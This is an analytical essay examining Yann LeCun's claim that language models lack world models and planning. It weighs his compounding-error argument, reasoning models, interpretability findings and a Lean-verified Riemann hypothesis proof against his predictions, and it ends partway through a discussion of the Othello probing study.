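# Yann LeCun's view that language models' uneven abilities come from missing world models and planning

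## What LeCun claims, and the comparison with cats and teenagers

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded to build an alternative to large language models.

Language models do well on some tasks that people find very hard and fail on others that a child manages without thinking. Many researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. LeCun attributes it to the lack of a model of how the world works and the ability to plan with it.

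A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and now often on images and other data, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. LeCun described how this works in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The network takes the text so far as input and assigns a probability to every token in its dictionary. The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In symbols, it draws token x(t) from the distribution p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1)). This is called autoregressive generation because each token depends on all the tokens before it.

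"World model" has a narrower meaning for LeCun than for many other people. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he defined it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state: s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). The state needs to include only what matters for the action. To plan, the system uses f to predict the outcomes of several possible sequences of actions, then chooses the sequence with the best predicted outcome. For example, a driver approaching a bend can imagine taking it fast, foresee the skid, and brake. LeCun (2022) notes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that engineers have controlled machines this way since the 1950s, but he wants the machine to learn f by itself.

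### The diagnosis

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligent behaviour needs an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.
2. LLMs have none of these, or "can only do them in a very primitive way".
3. Next-token prediction works because text consists of discrete symbols from a finite dictionary, so a network can give each possible continuation a probability. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video, and the physical world resembles video far more than text.
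4. LLMs therefore do well where a task comes down to a sequence of discrete symbols, and badly elsewhere.
5. Making the same kind of model bigger will not close the gap.

The first two premises come from the 2024 interview, and the rest appear in both the interview and the 2022 paper. Premise 2 diagnoses missing abilities, while premise 3 diagnoses a limit on the kind of material the training method can handle. The two lead to the same prediction for robots but different predictions for computer code and mathematics. Code and mathematics consist entirely of symbols, so premise 3 predicts success, but they also seem to require reasoning and planning, so premise 2 predicts trouble.

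LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful. In the interview he said that people can build a whole ecosystem of applications around them, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in Paris in July 2026 he again called them useful and said they handle sequences of symbols well. In the 2022 paper he wrote that they have a surprisingly large amount of background knowledge, but that much of common sense appears in no text. By common sense he means a collection of world models that an agent can use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. People acquire it by interacting with the physical world, and LLMs have only a shallow version because they lack that interaction.

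### Moravec's paradox, the teenager and the cat

The puzzle is older than LLMs. In the early 1970s, when programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers. In *The Universal Robot*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) recalled the shock of the results. The reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed altogether, performing well below a six-month-old child. Some twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers often do well at what people find hard, such as chess, and badly at what people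 find easy, such as grasping objects.

Moravec explained it by evolution. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, but they hadn't noticed because they had no competitors to compare themselves with. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal to a person in narrow fields such as chess or theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

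That explanation does not require a missing component. Moravec expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years, but he did not think hardware would be enough. He forecast that in the 2020s a "software world-modeler" would let a robot simulate its surroundings and its own actions before acting. His example is a kitchen robot that rehearses making Beef Stroganoff in simulation until its elbow stops hitting the cabinet. This is close to what LeCun proposed thirty-one years later.

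LLMs can pass the bar exam, but LeCun often points out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt, and any house cat can plan complex actions. All three comparisons are in the slides of a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The driving example is about how little practice a person needs, and the table example is about doing a task with none. The cat gets around a house very well without words, so whatever it relies on did not come from text.

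It does not follow that a system trained on text could never reach the same abilities by another route. The cat is also the weakest of the three as a test, because LeCun attaches no particular task to it, so nobody could tell when a machine had matched it. The comparison is even looser in the 2022 paper, where LeCun reports as a "widely-held opinion" that no AI system has common sense even at the level of a house cat, and offers no measurement.

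LeCun repeated two of these examples in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said there are still no robots that can do what a ten-year-old can do "even without any training", and no fully autonomous level-five cars. Level five, the top of the car industry's scale, means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in all conditions. Level-four cars also need no driver, but they keep to set areas and conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, already sells rides in them in several American cities.

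The driving example is still true as stated, but it is weaker evidence than it was in 2022, when LeCun wrote that the best systems were very far from human reliability on the road. The part about learning holds up best. In the 2022 paper, LeCun described systems that had gone through millions of practice runs in simulation and had hundreds of behaviours programmed by hand, whereas a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours with an instructor.

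The table example also still holds, but it depends heavily on the words "without any training". A robot that clears tables after its makers have collected thousands of demonstrations would not meet that condition. Without the condition, the question is how well a robot can clear tables, including which kitchens it can work in, how fast it works and how many plates it breaks.

### From "can't really reason" to "predictable sequences"

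LeCun's wording on mathematics and reasoning has changed a good deal. In March 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that LLMs "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan." The Harvard slides from the same month list uses LLMs are good for, including help with writing code, and those they are not good for, including "Reasoning, planning, math" and using tools such as calculators and search engines.

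LeCun was still making bold forecasts in October 2025, when he predicted in Seoul that LLMs "will become obsolete within five years" (The Financial News, 2025). A year later, in the same city, he instead emphasized, in Nam's paraphrase, that next-word prediction excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, and that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. The Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying at the same event that current AI only replays knowledge that humanity has already built up, except in mathematics and software development. "Predictable sequences" may be more Nam's phrase than LeCun's, but in both reports he singles out the same two fields.

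LeCun's change of position is partly a refinement and partly a retreat. The 2022 paper gives two reasons why scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI. The first, which is premise 3, is that generative models of tokens suit text but not continuous signals such as video. LeCun can fairly say that he held this view all along, and conceding that LLMs are good at code and mathematics does not contradict it. The second, which is premise 2, is that such models are capable of only "very limited forms of reasoning", since nothing in them allows a search for the best course of action. He has partly retreated from this premise, as he listed mathematics among LLMs' failures in 2024 but among their strengths in 2026.

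Calling these fields predictable does not solve the problem. Each step of a proof may be easy to check, but a proof that nobody has found yet is hardly predictable in the ordinary sense. The description explains very little unless LeCun says in advance, rather than after models have succeeded, which symbolic tasks count as predictable.

A test of intelligence that LeCun has endorsed raises a similar difficulty. In 2026, according to The Decoder, he suggested that current LLMs are not intelligent, because intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". An open mathematical problem seems a good example of not knowing, so any LLM that solves one seems to pass the test. LeCun could reply that such a model has trained on a great deal of other mathematics, but mathematicians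 have also trained this way.

### Does unevenness point to a missing part?

Even if LLMs are uneven in just the way LeCun describes, his claim that they lack a component is an inference to the best explanation, and there are other explanations to compare it with.

The obvious alternative explanation is a shortage of robot training data. LLM developers could collect trillions of words that people had already put online for other reasons; in 2024 LeCun put a typical training set at about 10 trillion tokens. No comparable record exists of how hands move, how hard they press and what happens to the objects they handle. Perhaps an ordinary network would learn to clear tables if it had one. LeCun partly agrees. In his 2022 paper, he starts from the point that practice in the real world is expensive and dangerous, and calls for machines that learn mostly by watching. The two explanations differ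 on what more robot data would do. If scarcity is the only problem, ordinary networks should improve steadily with more demonstrations, even in kitchens they have never seen, whereas if LeCun is right, they should keep failing on whatever the demonstrations left out.

Another possible explanation is that some tasks are easier to check than others. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line, millions of times at little cost, and developers can train a model by rewarding each success. It is much harder to score how well a robot has cleared a table, and failed attempts can break things. Ease of checking could also explain unevenness among tasks that consist entirely of symbols. Novels, business plans and proofs are all sequences of tokens, so if LLMs have improved faster at proofs than at novels, LeCun's remark at Davos in January 2026 that "language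 is easy" does not explain the difference.

The teenager's 20 hours of driving practice follow some 17 years of watching, moving and riding in cars, and a very long evolution before that. LeCun accepts the point about childhood, and he explains the 20 hours by the background knowledge people gain from years of observation. Evolution is a harder problem for his argument. Moravec thought that evolution took millions of years to produce the knowledge of when a height is dangerous or how hard to throw a stone. If much of this knowledge is inborn, comparing a teenager's hours of practice with a machine's counts all of the machine's training but only the last part of what prepared the teenager to drive.

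Still, evolution did not prepare anyone for cars, which are less than 150 years old, so whatever a teenager brings to a driving lesson must be general enough to apply to them. "A model of how things move" seems a fair name for it. The objection therefore weakens the claim about how fast people learn much more than the claim that people have something today's robots lack.

None of these rival explanations rules out LeCun's. Scarce data could be why LLMs lack a good model of the physical world. But in that case more data might supply the missing model, and the call for a new kind of architecture would need a separate argument, which the comparison with cats and teenagers can't provide.

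### Hassabis, and whether human intelligence is general

All of these comparisons use people and animals as the standard, and in December 2025 LeCun got into a public quarrel about that standard. On a podcast he called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". He said human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. People are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore a large tree of moves, he said.

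Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximately such architectures. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it at all.

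LeCun's side answered at length in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, with LeCun as third author. They deny that people are general in either sense. Even if brains could compute anything in principle, they argue, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a small fraction of the possible problems. For example, there are 2^1024 different rules for turning ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no one could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

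On the narrow point, Hassabis and LeCun are mostly addressing different questions. Hassabis is describing what an architecture could learn without limits on time and memory, while LeCun is describing what a brain does learn within those limits, so both can be right. However, the paper poses a problem for LeCun's own diagnosis. Goldfeder and colleagues explain Moravec's paradox much as Moravec did, arguing that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, so the tasks they find easy are the ones that were critical to survival, which aren't necessarily simple. If so, a machine that is good with symbols and bad at handling dishes might just have a different specialism, and people's abilities would look uneven by comparison with the machine's.

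The paper avoids this problem by changing the goal from general intelligence to what it proposes calling "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do tasks they can't. The measure is how fast a system learns a new task. By that measure, the teenager's 20 hours are good evidence again, since they concern speed of learning rather than a list of skills, while the bar exam counts for very little. Speed of learning is probably the strongest basis for LeCun's argument. The paper recommends self-supervised learning (training a network to predict hidden or future parts of its own input, without human labels) and world models as the way to get it.

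By then the disagreement had already narrowed. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Hassabis and LeCun, in separate appearances at Davos in January 2026, both said today's LLMs are not enough for human-level intelligence. Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. He listed the gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Three of LeCun's four abilities are on that list, and the first gap is the one LeCun illustrates with the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours.

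Hassabis thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed and gave even odds of human-level AI within the decade, while LeCun said that LLMs would never reach it and that the field needed a completely different approach.

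## Writing one token at a time: errors, effort and planning ahead

LeCun calls for a completely different approach partly because an LLM writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. He argues that mistakes therefore pile up as an answer gets longer, that a hard question gets no more thought than an easy one, and that the model starts answering without a plan.

### Compounding errors

LeCun put the objection about mistakes as a formula in March 2023, in a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding. His slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the posts in which he explained it. Picture all possible answers as a branching tree, in which each token picks a branch, and the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token leaves the smaller tree.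 Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as n grows. Training can make e smaller, LeCun wrote, but cannot eliminate the problem. He hadn't softened this by September 2025, when his slides for a seminar at the same university, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), gave the formula again and added: "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

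Even with a low error rate of e = 0.001, or one fatal token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing written later can repair an error. (Miranda credits the argument to LeCun's 2022 paper, but that paper gives two other reasons for doubting that scaling will be enough.) LeCun states the independence assumption on his slides, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he called it "a very strong assumption".

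The ability to recover from errors matters most. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 5% chance at each token of getting back on track. In the long run it is on track 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%, of the time, however long the text. But over 10,000 tokens it would still go wrong about ten times, for about 20 tokens each time, and the chance of a text with no errors would be only 0.005%. Such temporary errors are acceptable when the model is working through a calculation and only the last line counts, but not when it is making bank transfers.

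LeCun could fairly reply that his tree rules out repair by definition, since a token leaves the tree only if no continuation can be correct. But if a correct answer may include a slip followed by "no, that's wrong" and a correction, the slip never left the tree. In that case, e measures only mistakes that no continuation can correct, which may be much rarer than slips.

The error rate needn't be constant either. Let e(t) be the chance of a fatal mistake at token t, given none so far. The probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of all the terms (1 − e(t)), even if errors aren't independent, and it shrinks to zero only if the e(t) add up to infinity. They would if e(t) never fell below some positive minimum. Whether such a minimum exists has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the formula. Some theorists still assume the pessimistic answer. *Limits of Reliability and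 Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a measure of error that later tokens can never reduce.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are nearly safe, because grammar and context pin them down. The danger lies in k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, so they replace LeCun's formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

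where e_non, the error rate of the ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context accumulates. If k also stops growing at some point, reliability stops falling. But the evidence for that is thin. The measurement they lean on puts key tokens at about 9% of ordinary text, and 9% of a text ten times as long is ten times as many key tokens. That would still give exponential decay, only slower. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

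In his slides, LeCun cites *Faith and Fate* (2023) as evidence. The paper, by Nouha Dziri and others, examines the limits of transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on tasks that combine many steps. It predates models trained to reason at length, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without first working anything out in writing, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

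This is worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes this record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Bigger models handled long texts better but were no less prone to this effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that, in repetitive tasks, earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. The formula's assumption that errors are independent therefore fails, but in a way that makes LLMs perform worse.

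However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Thinking looks like a repair mechanism, and it came from changing how the models are trained and used, while they still write one token at a time.

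LeCun says that "one can mitigate the problem", and the formula also implies that small gains in accuracy can mitigate it a great deal. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single questions, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

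### The same effort for every token

LeCun's objection about effort is that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token. Its network has a fixed number of layers, and each token takes one pass through them, so the computation for an answer is proportional to the number of tokens in it. In the 2024 interview, LeCun said this holds whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. He took this as a sign that reasoning in LLMs is "very, very primitive".

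LeCun is right that a model uses about the same amount of computation for each token. But the number of tokens can vary, and a model can write a great deal before it gives its answer. Each intermediate token becomes input for the next pass, so the text works like scratch paper, and a calculation too long for one pass can be spread over thousands. Developers now train models to use this by rewarding correct final answers, however long the working is. A model can then use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

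Sinha and colleagues measured the difference by asking models to add up many dictionary entries in one go. Without written working, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 failed when given more than six entries. R1, a related model trained to reason, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 432. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, as in LeCun's formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would imply about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

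LeCun predicted part of this. In 2024 he expected that within a few years many systems would plan their answers and devote more resources to harder problems, but he said their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Reasoning models do devote more resources to harder problems, but the blueprint has changed much less than he expected, since they still predict one token after another.

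He replied in that interview that a system that generates many candidate answers and keeps the best one is searching, but in a "horribly inefficient way", because the whole LLM has to run for every candidate. He would rather adjust an abstract representation of the answer step by step and turn it into text at the end. This takes less computation because, if the function that scores an answer is smooth, its gradient shows how to change every number in the representation at once, while scoring a finished text only shows how good that text was.

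In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate outputs and select among them are no longer pure LLMs. He agrees when James Manyika, a senior Google executive, remarks that generating and selecting is also a form of search. This position is much weaker than the claim that language models "can't really reason". LeCun still claims that other methods would reach the same answers with less computation, but the rest of the disagreement is about what to call the current methods.

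Reasoning models also do more than generate many answers and select one, which is the practice LeCun calls wasteful. A model can abandon an approach that fails and try another within a single text. Taking a majority vote over many separate attempts does help with short problems, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics questions. But on the long sums, Sinha and colleagues found that voting added little, while longer written reasoning added a lot.

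LeCun's method also needs a gradient. A program's test suite or a proof checker returns only pass or fail, which provides no gradient, so the method would need a smooth learned substitute, and the search would be only as good as that substitute. In code and mathematics, where LLMs are strongest, these checks are exact and already available. His efficiency argument is probably better suited to robots, which act in a continuous world.

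### Planning the answer

LeCun argued in 2024 that people plan what they will say before they say it, and that much of this planning is independent of language, since a mathematical idea is the same whether the speaker expresses it in French or English. He said an LLM just produces "one word after the other", like a distracted person who answers an easy question without thinking.

A model that writes one word at a time may still prepare later words in advance. Jack Lindsey and colleagues looked for such preparation in rhyming verse in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 interpretability study from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these influenced each other. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a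 second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". So the planned ending shaped the words before it, and LeCun's statement that LLMs don't plan their answers is false as a general claim. But planning one line of verse falls well short of planning a course of action in LeCun's sense.

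Longer tasks come closer to requiring planning. The evaluation group METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues report that by early 2025, METR had found this length doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold between March 2025 and December 2026. An agent that completes hours of programming has to decide what to do first and change course when something fails. But a crash can prompt it to try something else, so success doesn't prove that the agent foresaw much.

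In the 2024 interview, LeCun granted that LLMs can produce plans at any level that words can describe, provided they have trained on similar ones. He said they could not plan for situations they had never encountered. A long, difficult task that nobody had ever completed would be a good test of that claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

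The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Their shared library already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

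By LeCun's formula, a model would need to average no more than about one fatal mistake per 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a single pass. Much of the original length proved unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. For the same chance of writing that version correctly, a model would still need to average no more than about one fatal mistake per 110,000 lines.

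A model doesn't need to be that accurate if it has a checker. If, for illustration, each of the 175,187 files had a one in ten chance of being right at the first attempt, the chance of getting them all right in one pass would be 1 in 10^175,187. But Lean rejects any file that contains a faulty step, so the model can try again. At an average of ten attempts per file, the whole set would take about 1.75 million attempts, which is a lot but feasible. Miranda anticipated this point in May 2026, suggesting that the important contrast may be between autoregressive models with a checker and those without one, and proposed measuring it.

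The proof refutes the conclusion LeCun drew from his algebra, but not the algebra itself. In 2023 he wrote that a solution would require LLMs to stop being autoregressive, but here a checker solved the problem instead. He can answer that an LLM with a checker is not a pure LLM, and that few fields have anything like Lean. In *Learning Abstractions* he notes that outside programs and proofs, a person usually has to judge the output. His argument about errors still largely applies to work such as a long legal opinion, which has no comparable automatic checker.

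A checker can't explain the planning, though. Lean can check whether a step follows, but it doesn't choose which intermediate results to aim for, and no number of retries would complete a proof that had been broken into badly chosen pieces. In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He singles out, for example, Claude's suggestion to repeat a central construction about √X times for a sum over numbers up to X.

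LeCun's idea that LLMs can only reuse plans they have trained on fits this case badly. The argument used known ingredients, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But no training text contained a plan that worked, because nobody had one.

It is harder to say how much of the plan was Claude's. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since his student days, and Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that describes months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. The same report contrasts this with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are less famous, but a human could have done much less of the planning for them.

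## Whether language models have a world model

LeCun's objection about world models mostly concerns the physical world. A model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, without knowing what happens when someone knocks over a cup. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026), he called current models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

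Whether it is fair to say that language models lack a world model depends partly on what counts as one, since researchers use the term for at least three things. A situation model is an internal representation of whatever a text describes. A network that reads the moves of a board game has one if its internal activity encodes where the pieces stand. An action predictor estimates what an action will do, and this is what LeCun means by a world model. Many people now also call video generators such as OpenAI's Sora world models, because their clips look like the world.

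LeCun denies that LLMs have an action predictor. Brown University quotes him as saying that it is a bad way to act "if you're not able to predict the consequences of it". He is less definite about situation models, though he plainly doubts that LLMs have good ones. He accepts that video generators make convincing clips, but thinks building them is the wrong way to get an action predictor.

The three overlap. An LLM that explains what will happen if someone tips a full glass is predicting the result of an action, and a video generator that responds to a steering wheel does the same in pixels.

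### Why text might not be enough

LeCun's first reason is that people don't write down what everybody knows. "You don't need to communicate the stuff that is common," he said in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast. His second reason is a comparison of quantities. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

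LLM: 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes

By this count, the child has taken in nearly 60 times as much data through the eyes alone, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text.

LeCun gave different figures in a late 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports that he put the training text of the largest LLMs at 30 trillion words and a child's visual data at about 10^14 bytes, which makes the two roughly equal. The article still gives 20 megabytes a second for the optic nerve, which would produce 10^15 bytes, so one of its figures must be wrong. A rate of about 2 megabytes a second would fit the lower total. If that total is right, the child no longer receives more data than an LLM, and the argument has to be that a child learns about gravity while an LLM learns much less from the same amount of data.

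Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment before. Compressed to five megabits a second, as in an ordinary high-definition stream, 16,000 hours of video come to about 3.6 × 10^13 bytes, less than twice LeCun's 2024 figure for text. Fridman similarly objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more than a byte of vision.

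LeCun agreed that visual data is redundant, and replied that this favours vision. Self-supervised learning finds structure that makes one part of the data predictable from another, so it learns more from redundant data. He is right that a network can't learn to predict data with no redundancy, because such data looks random. But his reply means that he can't argue from the number of bytes alone, since a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive very redundant data and learn almost nothing from it.

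People blind from birth raise another difficulty, since they reason well and know that cups fall. LeCun could answer that touch also carries a lot of data, since in the same interview he put its bandwidth close to that of vision, with hearing a little lower. But a child who learns about tables by touch learns largely by pushing them, whereas LeCun thinks babies learn mostly by watching. The case suggests that a mind needs some contact with the world, but not necessarily 10^15 bytes of video.

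LeCun told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in "some reality", which could be simulated rather than physical. By that standard, an LLM that learns by running programs and reading the results has some grounding too, though in an environment of files and error messages.

The leading models also train on images, and often on video. In 2024 LeCun dismissed such additions as "hacks". Developers typically trained a separate vision system to turn each picture into token-like inputs for the LLM. He called this "cheating" and said it used language as a crutch for poor vision. He wanted machines to first understand the world without language, as cats do. He said combining vision and language would eventually be "a winner", but that it was too early to do so.

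That is a reasonable research strategy, but a weak objection to the resulting models. If a model knows how tables behave, it hardly matters whether captions helped it learn. Once training includes video, the limited information in text can't fully explain what a model lacks. LeCun then has to show that the way it learns from video is flawed.

### The object on the table

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the testable example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object will move with the table. He said he believed that no text in the world explains this, and that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

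Today's chatbots correctly answer that friction carries the object along, and that it may slide or topple if the push is sudden. LeCun's prediction about that question was wrong, and his critics have often cited it against him.

LeCun could reply that a model may have read the answer, since transcripts of the interview are online and the text he thought didn't exist has existed since 2022. A fair test needs new situations. Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues built INTUIT, a test that uses a program to generate short stories and asks about physical and social common sense. The 147 people who took it generally did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model o3-mini, especially on questions about what objects are for and what characters intend. All four models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

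*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) used material that psychologists had written for people in 2004, about how the form, history and use of everyday objects combine to make them work. GPT-3 showed no sign of encoding that causal structure, but GPT-4 did. This counts against the idea that a bigger model of the same general kind would never learn such things, though it doesn't prove that text alone was enough, because GPT-4 could also take images as input.

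By March 2024 LeCun's position had changed somewhat, and he granted that a model could learn from text that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers. Fridman suggested that physics is implicit in ordinary writing, so a reader of enough jokes about knocked-over cups could work out that cups fall and break. LeCun disagreed, and said that most of what babies learn about the world is "just not present in text". His examples now included standing up from a chair, because nobody can describe each millisecond of the muscle control in words.

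The chair is a better example than the table, but it supports a narrower claim. Words are good enough to convey that the object will move, but bad at conveying how hard to push or what the hand should do when the table sticks. A text-trained model may therefore predict the effects of actions well enough to answer questions people can put into words, while its predictions are useless for controlling an arm.

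### What next-token prediction can teach

Brown argued in the debate that training a model on the simple goal of predicting the next token can produce complicated internal mechanisms, just as evolution produced eyes and brains by selecting only for reproduction. As evidence, he cited Mathematical Olympiad problems that models had solved without having seen them in training, and studies of models' internal circuits that had found pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were levelling off.

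LeCun replied with his usual objection that the method doesn't carry over from text to the physical world. He also argues from history. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, he has watched three generations of researchers wrongly announce that human-level intelligence was near. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including his own very confident one about "GPT 5000".

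Brown's evidence came from mathematics and LeCun's from physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, so each could accept most of the other's facts. Results since the debate have favoured Brown on mathematics, but they don't show whether the mechanisms models develop for symbols by learning to predict also work for physical objects.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, has long held that LLMs do understand, because predicting the next word very well requires understanding what came before it. LeCun disagrees, and said in 2024 that "we're fooled by their fluency". He was still explaining the disagreement in May 2026, in an Unsupervised Learning interview whose full title ends "& Why Hinton is Wrong" (*Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, 2026).

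Hinton's claim can be partly tested by training a network to predict something with a known hidden structure, and then checking whether the network has found that structure. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-style network only on lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games, without giving it the board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained probes, which are small networks that read information from the first network's activity, and could use them to identify which squares held black or white discs. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a flipped disc, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

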